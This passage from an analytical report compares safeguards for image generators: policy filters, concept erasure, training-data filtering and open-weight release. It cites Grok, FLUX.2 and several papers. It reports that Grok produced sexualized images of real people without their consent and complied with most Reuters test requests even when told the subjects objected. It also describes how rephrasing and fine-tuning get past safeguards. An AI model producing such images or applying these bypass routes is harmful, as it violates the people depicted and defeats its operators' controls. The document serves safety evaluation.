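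This flexibility requires computing power on every request. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. To save time and money, it uses small classifiers to pick out the content that the slower model should examine. It also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a model reasoning from the policy text.

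To put the same rule in the weights, the company needs a list of living artists and a harmless anchor for each name. With a closed-form method, the edit may be the quickest step. Checking takes longer because the company has to test neighboring styles, general quality and composition before releasing the new version.

If a new version of the generator causes problems on the company's own servers, the company can restore the old weights, but this also undoes every other improvement in the new version. If it has published the weights, it can only release another version, and the copies people have already downloaded stay as they were. What a rule covers can also change over time without anyone editing the rule. If the rule protects the styles of living artists, for example, and one of them dies, the company can delete the name from a filter's list, but a generator edited to remove the style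 would have to learn it again.

### One generator, three customers

Now suppose the company runs one generator for a medical publisher, a children's app and a general chatbot. They might want these rules:

| User | Anatomical drawing of a nude torso | Nude Venus, oil painting | Photo of a real person, edited to show a bikini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical publisher | Allow | Block | Block |
| Children's app | Block | Block | Block |
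| Chatbot, adult | Allow | Allow | Depends on the country |
| Chatbot, under 18 | Allow | Block | Block |

With filters, the software looks up the product, the user's likely age and the country, and gives the filter the matching rules along with the picture. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assembles policies in much the same way. It combines one set of rules for each of seven kinds of risk, such as nudity, privacy and regulated goods, and blocks a picture if any of the seven sets forbids it. If the medical publisher later wants classical paintings for a history of anatomy, the company edits one entry. OpenAI already restricts some categories of pictures for users it believes may be under 18.

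A generator doesn't normally receive the user's age or country, so the company would need five versions of it to put these rules in the weights. Two of those would be for the adult chatbot, whose rules depend on the country. The company would have to store and test all five, and add any new rule for all users to each one. It could instead train one generator to follow a policy supplied with the prompt. The company could then change rules by editing text again, but only to the extent that training had taught the generator to follow unfamiliar rules.

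The generator that the children's app shares with the publisher must be able to draw a naked torso, so only the filters protect the children from nudity. Erasing nudity from the weights would protect them better, but the generator could then no longer draw the torso for the publisher, and no filter could restore it.

### Does a filter follow the new rule?

Editing a policy takes minutes, but the filter may not apply the new version correctly. Piao and colleagues tested this with 62 pairs of pictures. In each pair, an image editor had turned an unsafe picture into a nearly identical safe one, for example by changing a weapon into a camera. People labeled all the pictures under five policies, from one that allowed nearly everything to one that forbade even a kiss.

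The researchers then fine-tuned an open-weight vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, on one policy at a time. After ordinary fine-tuning on the most permissive policy, the model called every picture safe, which was right under that policy but gave an F1 score of zero under the other four. F1 scores count both missed violations and false alarms. Fine-tuning on the second-strictest policy raised the score under that policy from 71 to 74 but lowered it under the strictest from 70 to 58. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts instead of training the model to copy them, did less damage.

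Fine-tuning can also damage a filter's other abilities, as it can a generator's. QwenGuard, an existing filter trained on one set of rules, scored 85 on the benchmark that goes with those rules and 33 on the test by Piao and colleagues. It scored 12 on a general test of visual understanding, while the model it came from scored 55. Sometimes it returned a safety verdict when asked an ordinary question about a picture. However, damage to a filter doesn't affect how the generator draws.

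Song and colleagues made a stricter test from 265 pictures, nearly all of which some policies allow and others forbid. They paired policies that require opposite verdicts on the same picture, and counted a pair as correct only if the filter got both verdicts right. A filter that blocks everything gets half the verdicts right but scores zero on the pairs.

| Filter | Correct verdicts | Score on pairs (0 to 100) | Time per picture |
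|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51% | 1.6 | 0.3 seconds |
| SafeGuard-VL | 53% | 4.0 | 0.2 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% | 18.8 | 1.1 seconds |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 45.5 | 1.0 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74% | 50.6 | 6.0 seconds |
| PolicyShiftGuard, larger version | 78% | 72.1 | 0.2 seconds |

Piao and colleagues built SafeGuard-VL to adapt to new policies, so its result here is disappointing. Llama Guard 4, Meta's purpose-built filter, did about as well as chance. The general-purpose commercial models did better, but even the best failed about half of the pairs.

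PolicyShiftGuard is Song and colleagues' own filter. They trained it on pairs of policies for the same picture, with an extra loss:

pair loss = max(0, m − [s(block | strict policy) − s(block | lenient policy)])

Here s is the model's score for blocking the picture, and m is the gap the researchers want between the two scores. Suppose m is 1 and the model gives 2.0 under the strict policy and 1.8 under the lenient one. The gap is 0.2, so the loss is 0.8, and training pushes the scores apart. Once the gap reaches 1, the loss is zero. A model that ignores the policy and reacts only to nakedness, for example, can't bring the loss to zero, because it gives the same picture the same score both times. Without this loss, the larger version's average F1 score fell from 77 to 59.

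The filter did less well on policies it had not trained on. It got 70% of those verdicts right, compared with 78% for Gemini, although it still did better than Gemini on the pairs. The labels came from a program that applied the rules to three vision-language models' descriptions of each picture, and people who checked them agreed with 88% to 90%. Neither study tested OpenAI's monitor, which may follow its written policies much better than these filters do. But an operator who edits a policy and skips the testing could easily end up with a filter that still applies the old one.

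### How OpenAI changed its rules

OpenAI loosened one rule and tightened another when it launched GPT-4o's image generation in March 2025. For the DALL·E generators, it had tried to prevent any picture of a public figure. For GPT-4o, it allowed pictures of adult public figures, under the same rules that apply to uploaded photos of people, and let public figures opt out. It also added a rule to refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist, and called this a conservative approach while it learned how artists used the system.

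OpenAI doesn't identify the layer that enforces either rule, and it had also replaced the generator, so this wasn't purely a change of filters. But it wrote that the new generator could often draw a public figure from a text prompt and could imitate some artists, so the abilities were in the weights and the rules determined when users could use them. An opt-out list also suits a filter well, because honoring a request means adding one name, whereas doing so in the weights would require another erasure.

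The biological-risk rule for ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a clearer case. OpenAI adapted its existing biological policy to images and gave the new version to its monitor. It reported no change to the generator for this purpose.

OpenAI couldn't fix every problem with new rules. When a prompt described one person without specifying gender, such as "a doctor", GPT-4o drew a man 79% of the time. A filter that judges one picture at a time can't correct this, because no single picture of a male doctor breaks a rule. OpenAI planned to train the model further on more diverse examples and expected improvement "in the coming months", while its new rules applied from the first day.

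Joanne Jang, who led work on model behavior at OpenAI, gave the reasons for the looser rules in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), describing a move from blanket refusals toward preventing real-world harm. She argued that AI lab employees should not decide what people may create, and that these employees keep discovering uses they hadn't imagined. Broad restrictions feel safe, she wrote, but they mean people have to justify everyday uses such as memes against hypothetical worst cases, and nobody counts the good things that people never make because of the restrictions.

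Jang's examples show what the older approach got wrong. The model had refused to make a person in a picture heavier or to make someone's eyes look more Asian, which implied that being heavy or Asian was offensive. OpenAI didn't ban swastikas outright because they appear in history lessons, and worked on better ways to detect harmful uses. For public figures, it preferred an opt-out list to deciding who was important enough to protect. The exception was minors, for whom OpenAI chose the stricter option each time.

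Jang expected people to accuse OpenAI of lowering its standards, and replied that this would overlook the team's research and debate. This is a weak answer, since careful people can still lower a standard. Her better argument is that OpenAI had more precise technical tools, so it could allow a subject and still block the harmful part. That depends on the filters, and the tests above suggest that many apply such distinctions poorly. The opt-out list also leaves it to the people depicted to find out about it and object.

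### Grok's rules in January 2026

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photos. Elon Musk owns both X and xAI, the company that makes Grok. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women, according to separate estimates by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Users also targeted photos of children.

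X changed the rules twice in a week. On 9 January, it limited image editing to paying users, according to a timeline by Futurism (2026). Thubron (2026), in *X blocks Grok from generating revealing images of real people*, found that this only stopped free users who asked Grok in a public reply. By then governments were also acting, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked access. Futurism reports that they blocked all of X, but The Independent's *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* mentions only Grok. On 14 January, X announced three further restrictions.

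| Restriction | Who it applied to | Where | What reporters found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January: image editing only for subscribers | Free users | Everywhere | Editing still worked on X's website, through a long press in its app, and in the separate Grok app |
| 14 January: no editing of real people into bikinis, underwear or similar clothing | All users of the Grok account on X, including subscribers | Everywhere | Rephrased requests often still worked |
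| 14 January: creating and editing images through the Grok account only for subscribers | Free users | Everywhere | Editing still worked from free accounts on X's apps and websites |
| 14 January: no generating of real people in such clothing | All users of the Grok account and of Grok within X | Countries where it is illegal, including the UK | Users in the UK could still undress photos of women |

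Thubron's account of the gaps after 14 January relies on tests by The Verge. X said the subscriber limit was for accountability, since it would make people who abuse the account easier to identify. According to The Shortcut's *Grok will no longer make people wear bikinis when prompted*, Musk added that Grok's setting for adult content should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, and that this would vary with local law. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) found that the changes stopped some of the more obvious requests but not more inventive ones.

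In a more systematic test, nine Reuters reporters in the US and the UK uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked Grok to make them sexually provocative or humiliating, often adding that the person had not agreed. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) on 14 to 16 January, just as the new rules took effect, and with 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January, a difference small enough to be chance. In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests. Grok's public account on X, though, was no longer producing sexualized pictures in large numbers.

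Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X's announcement, while regulators elsewhere continued their investigations. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that WIRED had found Grok still hosting explicit AI pictures of prominent women made without their consent. The company removed the pictures WIRED had found. They may have been made before or after the January rules, so the company may have failed to remove old pictures or to block new ones. A new filter rule applies only to later requests, so someone still has to find the pictures users made earlier.

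Some of the January restrictions must have been outside the weights. An image generator has no information about a user's location or subscription, so other software has to check. It is less clear whether the block on editing real people was in the weights. X could have used a prompt filter, an output filter, a chat-model refusal or fine-tuning, and rephrasing can get past any of them. The short time between the announcements suggests filters, but a quick edit to the weights was also possible.

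When Grok did not comply in the Reuters tests, it responded in several ways, which suggests it may have more than one layer of safeguards. In seven cases it described the request as inappropriate, which looks like a chat model's refusal. In others it gave a generic error, as a filter might, or drew a different, invented person. Reuters could not establish whether the model or the policy had changed between its two tests, and X and xAI did not answer its questions about this.

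### Easy to tighten, easy to loosen

A company that can tighten its filter rules in an afternoon can loosen them just as quickly. OpenAI says it often launches with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. A company might also loosen a filter for worse reasons, such as a competitor with fewer restrictions or pressure from a government. Outsiders might not notice, because the model's name and version number would stay the same.

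A limit in the weights takes more effort to remove than an external filter. To add an adult mode, a company whose generator had never learned to draw nudity would have to collect explicit pictures, train the generator on them and test the result, rather than just change a setting. More people inside the company would know about the decision and could object.

The history of Stable Diffusion suggests that this protection is modest. Stability AI replaced version 2.0 with the less strictly filtered version 2.1 within weeks. The need for retraining delayed the change but didn't prevent it. It also delayed the correction of a real mistake, since developers have to retrain a model to change bad rules as well as good ones.

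In Grok's case, governments and public anger pushed X the other way, toward stricter rules, and the people in the photos needed those changes quickly. But X at first restricted only one of several routes to the same feature. A limit inside a generator shared by all the routes might have prevented this.

A company can also leave the weights alone and make its filter rules harder to loosen. It could publish each version of its policy with a date, or require that people who don't answer to the product team approve changes. Outsiders can repeat a fixed set of requests every few weeks, as Reuters did twice in January. With enough requests, this test would reveal an unannounced loosening as readily as an improvement, but it would not show which layer had changed.

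## What happens to each safeguard when the weights are published?

The rules in the previous section assume that the company runs the generator. Once it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can choose which other software to run alongside them and can train the generator further.

### Why a shipped filter is optional

A filter that comes with an open-weight generator is a separate program, and the generator draws the same picture without it. The filter therefore works only if the person running the generator also runs the filter. Stable Diffusion's first safety checker worked this way in 2022.

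Some people leave a filter out for innocent reasons. It may black out harmless pictures, and it uses extra computing power and memory, as *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) points out. A company building a children's app on the generator has good reason to keep the filter, but someone who wants to make forbidden pictures has no reason to. A shipped filter therefore mostly protects people who never wanted a harmful picture, such as a user who asks for a crowded beach and unexpectedly gets nudity.

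A developer can try to make filtering compulsory through the license. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev*, the download page for its largest open-weight generator, the files include filters that check both the request and the picture for sexual and copyright-infringing content. The license requires users to run filters or review pictures by hand. The company says it may contact known deployers at random to check that they do, but it has no way to check on people it doesn't know about.

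Users must share contact details and accept the license to download the model from that page. Unsloth, a company that makes software for fine-tuning models, has also published the weights. Unsloth's *FLUX.2-dev* describes this copy as an "ungated mirror", which people can download without that step. Unsloth left the weights and the license terms unchanged, and nothing suggests that it wanted to weaken the safeguards. But Black Forest Labs can no longer assume that it has contact details for everyone who has the model.

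### What ordinary fine-tuning does to an erased concept

Trained-in safeguards come with every copy of the weights, so how long they last depends on what people do to the weights afterwards. People often fine-tune open generators, usually to teach them a particular face, product or drawing style. The Black Forest Labs page lists 26 fine-tuned versions of FLUX.2 dev and 65 adapters, which are small add-on files that change what a generator draws.

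*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether erased concepts stay erased after harmless fine-tuning. The researchers used seven methods to erase concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, then fine-tuned each edited generator on other subjects from the same category. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they trained it on randomly chosen pictures of other celebrities. They did the same for the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), and a group of unsafe themes (self-harm, hate, violence and harassment). Automatic classifiers measured how often the generator still drew the erased concept.

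The table gives results for four of the seven methods on version 1.4. Each cell shows how often the concept appeared after erasure, then after fine-tuning.

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 0% → 10% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0% → 37% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 32% → 88% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 10% → 27% | 5% → 3% | 28% → 32% |
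| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2% → 3% | 65% → 67% |

With ESD and EraseDiff, the celebrities and objects mostly came back, although the fine-tuning was not meant to restore them. The Iron Man results varied a lot between runs, so the smaller differences there may not mean much. UCE's edits were the most durable, but its edit for unsafe themes was weak to begin with. It left 65% of those pictures unsafe even before the fine-tuning, so there was little to undo.

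The earlier two-number example shows how a concept can return without any pictures of it. The closed-form edit left the matrix at (0, 1.33), which gave "nudity", with the embedding (1, 0), an effect of 0. Suppose someone fine-tunes the generator on photos of sculptures, and this raises the effect of "sculpture", (0.8, 0.6), from 0.8 to 1. The smallest change to the matrix that does this adds 0.2 × (0.8, 0.6), which gives about (0.16, 1.45). "Nudity" now has an effect of 0.16, although none of the photos showed a nude person.

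This happened because the two embeddings overlap. If the embedding of "sculpture" had been (0, 1), the new training would not have changed the effect of "nudity". Suriyakumar and colleagues proved a similar result for a simplified, linear diffusion model, in which some of the erased concept returns whenever the new training overlaps with it, even slightly.

They also found that an erased concept could come back through a different prompt. After erasure and fine-tuning, a prompt for an airplane sometimes produced one of the erased cars. This happened with ESD, UCE and MACE in at least one of the object tests. An operator who tested only prompts for the erased concepts would miss it.

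People can also try to bring a concept back on purpose, and UCE's durability doesn't seem to help much then. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that light fine-tuning aimed at objects that ESD and UCE had removed brought them back in good quality. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an attack that reverses leading erasure methods based on fine-tuning, and proposes a new one. Its abstract claims only that the new method is more robust against this attack, so irreversibility remains a goal.

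### Training a generator to stay safe

Li and colleagues found that even purely harmless fine-tuning could make leading erasure methods almost as harmful as the generator had been before the erasure. They suspect that this happens because erasure methods make the generator safe at its current weights and ignore the nearby weights that a little more training would lead to. Their own method, ResAlign, takes those nearby weights into account. In simplified notation, it minimizes:

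loss = H(θ) + α × R(θ) + β × [H(θ′) − H(θ)]

θ is the generator's weights, and θ′ is those weights after simulated fine-tuning. H is the negative of the generator's noise-prediction error on a set of harmful pictures, so it falls as the generator gets worse at drawing them. R measures how far the generator's predictions on harmless prompts have drifted from the original generator's, and α and β set how much each term counts.

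The new term, in brackets, measures how much H would rise if someone fine-tuned the generator. Suppose the error on harmful pictures is 0.9 now and would fall to 0.5 after fine-tuning. H would then rise from −0.9 to −0.5, and the bracket would add 0.4 × β to the loss. Training therefore favors weights that regain the harmful ability slowly when fine-tuned.

Calculating exactly how each change to θ affects θ′ would mean keeping track of every step of the simulated fine-tuning, which takes too much memory. Li and colleagues instead treat θ′ as the solution to a simpler problem:

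choose θ′ to minimize (fine-tuning loss at θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖² / (2γ)

The second term keeps θ′ close to θ, with γ setting how close, so the effect of θ can be worked out from the end point alone. The pictures, fine-tuning method and settings are also varied during training so that the generator learns to resist more than one kind of fine-tuning.

They report that ResAlign stays safer than earlier methods after many kinds of fine-tuning, even when the new training pictures include harmful ones. They also tested an earlier method from Pan, Gao and colleagues' *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*. They found it only slightly more durable than ordinary erasure, and it noticeably worsened the model's harmless pictures.

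ResAlign also reduces quality. The version tuned for safety lost 41% of its score on the rewritten nudity prompts. Komaei Koma and colleagues also tested a version tuned to preserve quality, which lost 11% on those prompts and 3% on composition and still erased nudity completely. This is a much better trade-off. However, they didn't fine-tune either version afterwards, so their study supports the claims about quality loss but not those about durability.

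The approximation is another reason for caution. Li and colleagues justify it by saying that people typically start from a strong generator and take only a few training steps, so the weights stay close to where they began. That fits a hobbyist teaching a generator to draw her dog, but it poorly describes someone who is willing to keep training to restore the harmful ability. They report that ResAlign also withstood attacks designed against it, but other researchers would have to test it against much longer training before a developer could rely on that resistance.

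### FLUX.2 and the claim of ten times fewer vulnerabilities

Black Forest Labs used both kinds of safeguard for FLUX.2 and published more about the results than most developers of open generators. The family includes hosted models, such as FLUX.2 pro, and five open-weight models. The largest open-weight model, FLUX.2 dev, has 32 billion weights and came out in November 2025 (Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025)). The other four are smaller models called klein, which can run on less powerful computers.

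The company lists its safeguards in Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026). Before training, it filtered out several categories of nude and pornographic pictures, as well as known child sexual abuse material, which it identified with the help of the Internet Watch Foundation, a nonprofit that works against online abuse. After training, it ran several rounds of fine-tuning against two kinds of misuse, one that uses only a text prompt and one that alters an uploaded photo. Everything else depends on who runs the model:

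| Safeguard | On Black Forest Labs' own service | In a downloaded copy of FLUX.2 dev |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | The company runs them on prompts, uploads and finished pictures | Supplied with the model, and the user decides whether to run them |
| Marking pictures as AI-made | The company adds signed metadata | The code includes an example watermark |
| Response to misuse | The company can ban the account | The company can ask websites to take the material down |

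The license also differs among the five models. FLUX.2 dev and the two larger klein models have a non-commercial license. The two smallest klein models have Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that doesn't mention filters. Black Forest Labs expects the klein models to spread most widely on people's own computers, which means that two of the models most likely to spread have no filter requirement even in their license.

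The company had Cinder, an outside firm, run its main safety test. It says it also instructed Cinder to run the same tests on other companies' models, but it doesn't say who paid. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, and people labeled the pictures. Some prompts asked for forbidden pictures openly, while others disguised the request or came with uploaded photos. The test covered sexual pictures of identifiable people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. For the nonconsensual pictures, the labelers considered whether the person was undressed and still recognizable, among other things. For child sexual abuse material, they used criteria consistent with the legal definitions.

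Black Forest Labs reports that its five models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, including some that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance developed or funded. The difference is probably real, because people judged the pictures, the test included photo editing, and a few doubtful labels could not explain a tenfold gap.

However, the claim is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The company gives each model's rate relative to the most vulnerable one, Hunyuan Image 3.0, so readers can't tell whether its own models failed on one prompt in twenty or one in a thousand. Someone running a generator at home can also try again as often as they like. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Reducing r from 20% to 2% raises the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of success from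 14 to 149, which will discourage many people but not a patient one.

The rivals were also at a disadvantage. Cinder tested early, intermediate and final versions of the FLUX.2 models, and Black Forest Labs used the results to guide further fine-tuning. If the final prompts resembled the earlier ones, its models had already been adjusted for that kind of test and the others had not. Models that can only generate pictures, or only edit them, were given only part of the test.

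I find the company's other figure more informative. The company reports that fine-tuning reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models, so those versions had between 4 and 50 times as many vulnerabilities as the released ones. If a released model failed at a tenth of a rival's rate, its earlier version would have failed at 43% of the rival's rate given a 77% reduction, and at five times the rival's rate given a 98% reduction. Fine-tuning may therefore account for most of the advantage, and later fine-tuning tends to undo this kind of safeguard.

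Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the evaluation "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification". The company expects its safeguards to be harder to get around than those of other models, because someone would need more expertise, data and computing power. That is plausible, since an attacker has less to start from when the training data has been filtered, but it is still a prediction. The company could easily test part of it before release by fine-tuning each model on ordinary pictures, as Suriyakumar and colleagues did, and having Cinder run the same prompts again.

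It also reports that the remaining vulnerabilities almost disappear when a deployer uses standard moderation. This is reassuring for companies that build services on FLUX.2, but it doesn't apply to anyone who leaves the filters off.

### Does filtering the training data last longer?

If later fine-tuning can undo earlier fine-tuning, a developer might instead filter the training data, hoping that a generator can't recover what it never learned. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this filtering achieves. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which supplied some of the computing power, though several findings are inconvenient for a company that relies on filtering.

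Researchers trained the same generator from scratch several times, changing only the training pictures. An automatic classifier flagged 1.2% of the roughly 8 million pictures as unsafe. The researchers removed these pictures for one version, kept them for another, and duplicated them in two more so that they made up 5% and 9.6% of the total. They then tested each version on 1,000 ordinary prompts and 9,000 prompts meant to produce unsafe pictures.

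| Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe results, ordinary prompts | Unsafe results, adversarial prompts | Unsafe results, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 26.4% |

Filtering the training data made no difference for ordinary users, whose results were about 1% unsafe in every version. It did reduce unsafe results from adversarial prompts, but the generator trained without any pictures labeled unsafe still produced unsafe ones for 18% of those prompts.

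The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. When Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a collection of 1 million instead of 8 million, the share of unsafe results rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Removing a given percentage of the unsafe pictures should therefore help about as much in a large collection as in a smaller one.

They then investigated why the filtered generator was still unsafe. A stricter filter, which kept only pictures that four classifiers all labeled safe, lowered the rate from 16.6% to 13.6%. They attribute the remaining unsafe output to the generator's ability to combine harmless parts. Replacing the text encoder with one trained to avoid unsafe meanings lowered the rate to 9.6%.

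The training pictures in the main experiment came from other image generators, whose safeguards may have made the pictures unusually clean. When Friedrich and colleagues used 1.5 million filtered pictures from the web instead, the rate rose to 23.1%. Commercial generators learn mostly from the web, so this figure may be closer to what their developers can expect.

Filtering the training data worked best for nudity and other sexual content, which depend on the generator having seen what a body looks like. For hate and self-harm, there was no significant link between the share of unsafe training pictures and the results. Developers probably can't rely on filtered training data to prevent humiliating pictures of people.

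The fine-tuning test matters most for open weights. Friedrich and colleagues trained every version further on a small collection of attractive pictures that four classifiers had judged safe. Unsafe results rose in every version, and most in the cleanest one, from 16.6% to 25.3%. This filtered generator now produced unsafe results more often than the unfiltered 1.2% version had before fine-tuning.

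The gap between the cleanest version and the most contaminated one, trained on 9.6% unsafe pictures, shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9, so about 70% of the filter's safety benefit survived. But few developers would start with that many unsafe pictures. In the more realistic comparison, between 0% and 1.2% unsafe pictures, the published increases imply that the gap shrank from 4 points to at most 1.3. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the extra training made the generators more capable and realistic in general, which raises the measured rate whatever the new pictures show. If so, the generators may not have relearned anything specific, but most of the filter's benefit in the realistic comparison is gone either way.

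Friedrich and colleagues nevertheless call training-time measures more durable for open releases, because users can remove external filters. I think they're right about filters shipped with the model. Filtering the training data also looks better than erasure, since the erasure method ESD lost nearly all its effect on celebrities, but the two studies measured different things and nobody seems to have compared the methods directly.

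Hsiung, Pang and colleagues write in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that language models become particularly vulnerable to jailbreaks after further fine-tuning. Their claim concerns safety training added to a finished model, so it is consistent with what happens to erasure and safety fine-tuning in image generators. It doesn't show that filtering a language model's training data protects it for longer than safety training does.

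### Cost, lost abilities and putting the content back

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the recommendation that developers filter pictures of children out of any training data that includes adult sexual content. The paper tests whether this filtering works with a harmless substitute, using glasses in place of the sexual content.

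Their first objection is that the filters need a lot of computing power and still miss many pictures. The best of more than 20 automatic methods found 94% of the pictures of children, which would leave millions in a collection of billions. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. Labeling 34 million pictures with a method within their computing budget took eight powerful graphics processors nine days, and a collection of 2 billion would take roughly sixty times as long on the same equipment.

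This seems to contradict Friedrich and colleagues, who call filtering cheap and found no loss of quality in FID, caption match or a score that predicts human preferences. But the two groups filtered different things, and Friedrich and colleagues removed only about one picture in a hundred, while Creţu and colleagues' method removed more than a quarter. Friedrich and colleagues also didn't test composition, and FID can miss damage to composition, as an earlier section showed.

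The second objection is that filtering the training images also removes harmless abilities. In one of the two collections tested, removing images of children made it harder to generate a playground, probably because few playground photos were left. Prompts for "woman" and "mother" also became less likely to produce young women. The general quality score mostly did not change significantly, so a developer who relied on it would not have noticed.

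The last objection from Creţu and colleagues is the most serious for open weights, because even if a filter were perfect, someone could add the missing content afterwards. To test this, they chose a Pokémon character that appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained, so the generator could not have learned it. No prompt they tried produced the character. After further training on pictures of it, the generator drew it easily and could combine it with other things, such as glasses. In their main experiment, too, fine-tuning undid nearly all of the protection. They conclude that filtering out children gives "limited protection to closed-weight models and no protection to open-weight models".

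"No protection" seems slightly too strong to me as a general verdict on filtering. Many people will never train a model, and those who only type prompts into a downloaded one still benefit from the filter, as the Pokémon test shows. But the phrase is fair for anyone willing to train the model further. Creţu and colleagues sensibly propose that, for open weights, restoring a concept should take about as much effort as training a generator from scratch. No method described here comes close to meeting that standard.

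Being able to train the model further also weakens the objection about lost abilities. A medical publisher whose open generator was trained without images of nude torsos can train it on anatomical drawings, which it could not do with a hosted model unless the company offered that service. Someone with bad intentions could use the same technique, and a developer who has published the weights can't allow one use and forbid the other.

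### What open release gives in return

Black Forest Labs' *Responsible AI Development Policy* gives three reasons for sharing weights: more transparency, more experimentation by others, and wider access to creative tools. Elsewhere the company adds competition and lower costs. The company has a business interest in making these arguments, but there is good evidence for the ones about transparency and experimentation. Nearly all the independent research on erasure described above used Stable Diffusion, because researchers could download it, change it and measure the result. Rando and colleagues could examine its checker because they had the code.

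Open weights also let people work without sending their pictures to a company. This matters to a hospital with patient photos, or to an artist who doesn't want her sketches on someone else's server. People who run their own copy don't lose their work when a company changes its rules or withdraws a model.

Once the weights are published, the developer can't withdraw all the copies, even if someone finds a vulnerability, as Black Forest Labs acknowledges. It can still ask others for help. The company points to Hugging Face and CivitAI, where people share models and adapters, and says they are getting better at removing adapters made for sexual pictures of real people. This moderation can make harmful versions harder to find, which probably prevents a good deal of casual misuse, but it doesn't affect a version that someone trains and keeps private.

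The company's main argument for releasing FLUX.2 anyway is that the marginal risk is low, meaning that the release adds little to what people can already do. If more vulnerable generators are already available for download, someone who wants to misuse one gains little from a safer one. The company had Cinder test rival models to make this comparison. The argument is reasonable, and a popular generator with decent safeguards may even reduce harm by drawing people away from worse ones.

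But that holds only if the new model is no better at anything a misuser cares about. Black Forest Labs describes FLUX.2 dev as the most powerful open-weight model for generating and editing pictures, and better editing also helps people who want to alter photos of strangers. A full account of marginal risk would have to weigh that improvement against the model's lower failure rate per prompt.

Comparing a release only with its rivals also sets a standard that can fall over time. Friedrich and colleagues ran the same prompts on 17 open-weight generators released between October 2022 and early 2026, and the share of unsafe pictures rose by about 6 percentage points a year. They note that part of this rise may reflect more capable generators. But if the typical open model keeps getting less safe, each new one can be safer than its competitors but less safe than the models of a few years earlier.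 Black Forest Labs could avoid this problem by publishing how often its models fail, not only how they compare with others.

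## Who is responsible when a harmful image gets through?

Suppose a small company builds a photo-editing app on FLUX.2 dev and pays Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, to run the model. A user uploads a photo of a colleague and gets back a realistic nude picture of her. Four parties contributed to that picture, and each could have prevented it in a different way.

| Party | In the example | What it could have done | What it lacked |
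|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Black Forest Labs | Trained the generator against such edits, supplied filters, set license terms | Any view of requests to other companies' services |
| Host | Cloudflare | Checked requests and pictures on its servers, closed accounts | Knowledge of the app's audience and rules |
| App company | The small company | Added its own filters, asked for proof of consent, kept logs | Control over the weights on Cloudflare's servers |
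| User | The colleague's co-worker | Not asked for the picture | – |

One party often fills several of these roles. OpenAI is both the developer and the app company for ChatGPT, and it controls the service ChatGPT runs on. Someone who runs FLUX.2 dev at home is both host and user.

### What each party asks of the next

In the example, the FLUX.2 dev license requires whoever accepted it to filter or review pictures, which could be Cloudflare, the app company or both. Black Forest Labs' licenses for its most capable open models also prohibit unlawful uses, including breaches of privacy and biometric law. On its own service, Black Forest Labs promises to filter prompts, uploads and outputs "when law requires", and to help customers choose the right level of moderation for their products. So even when the developer is also the host, it leaves part of the decision about moderation to the app company.

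The license for FLUX.2 klein 4B does not require users to run a filter. The chip company NVIDIA, which offers the model through a trial service, writes on its information page, *flux.2-klein-4b*, that users "should implement robust safety guardrails", such as content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls. It also holds users responsible for inputs and outputs, and for updating the guardrails as risks change. NVIDIA points them to its own filter, Cosmos Guardrail, and notes that it neither developed nor owns klein 4B. This advice is sensible, but "should" is weaker than a license condition, and a company that downloads the model from somewhere else may never see the page.

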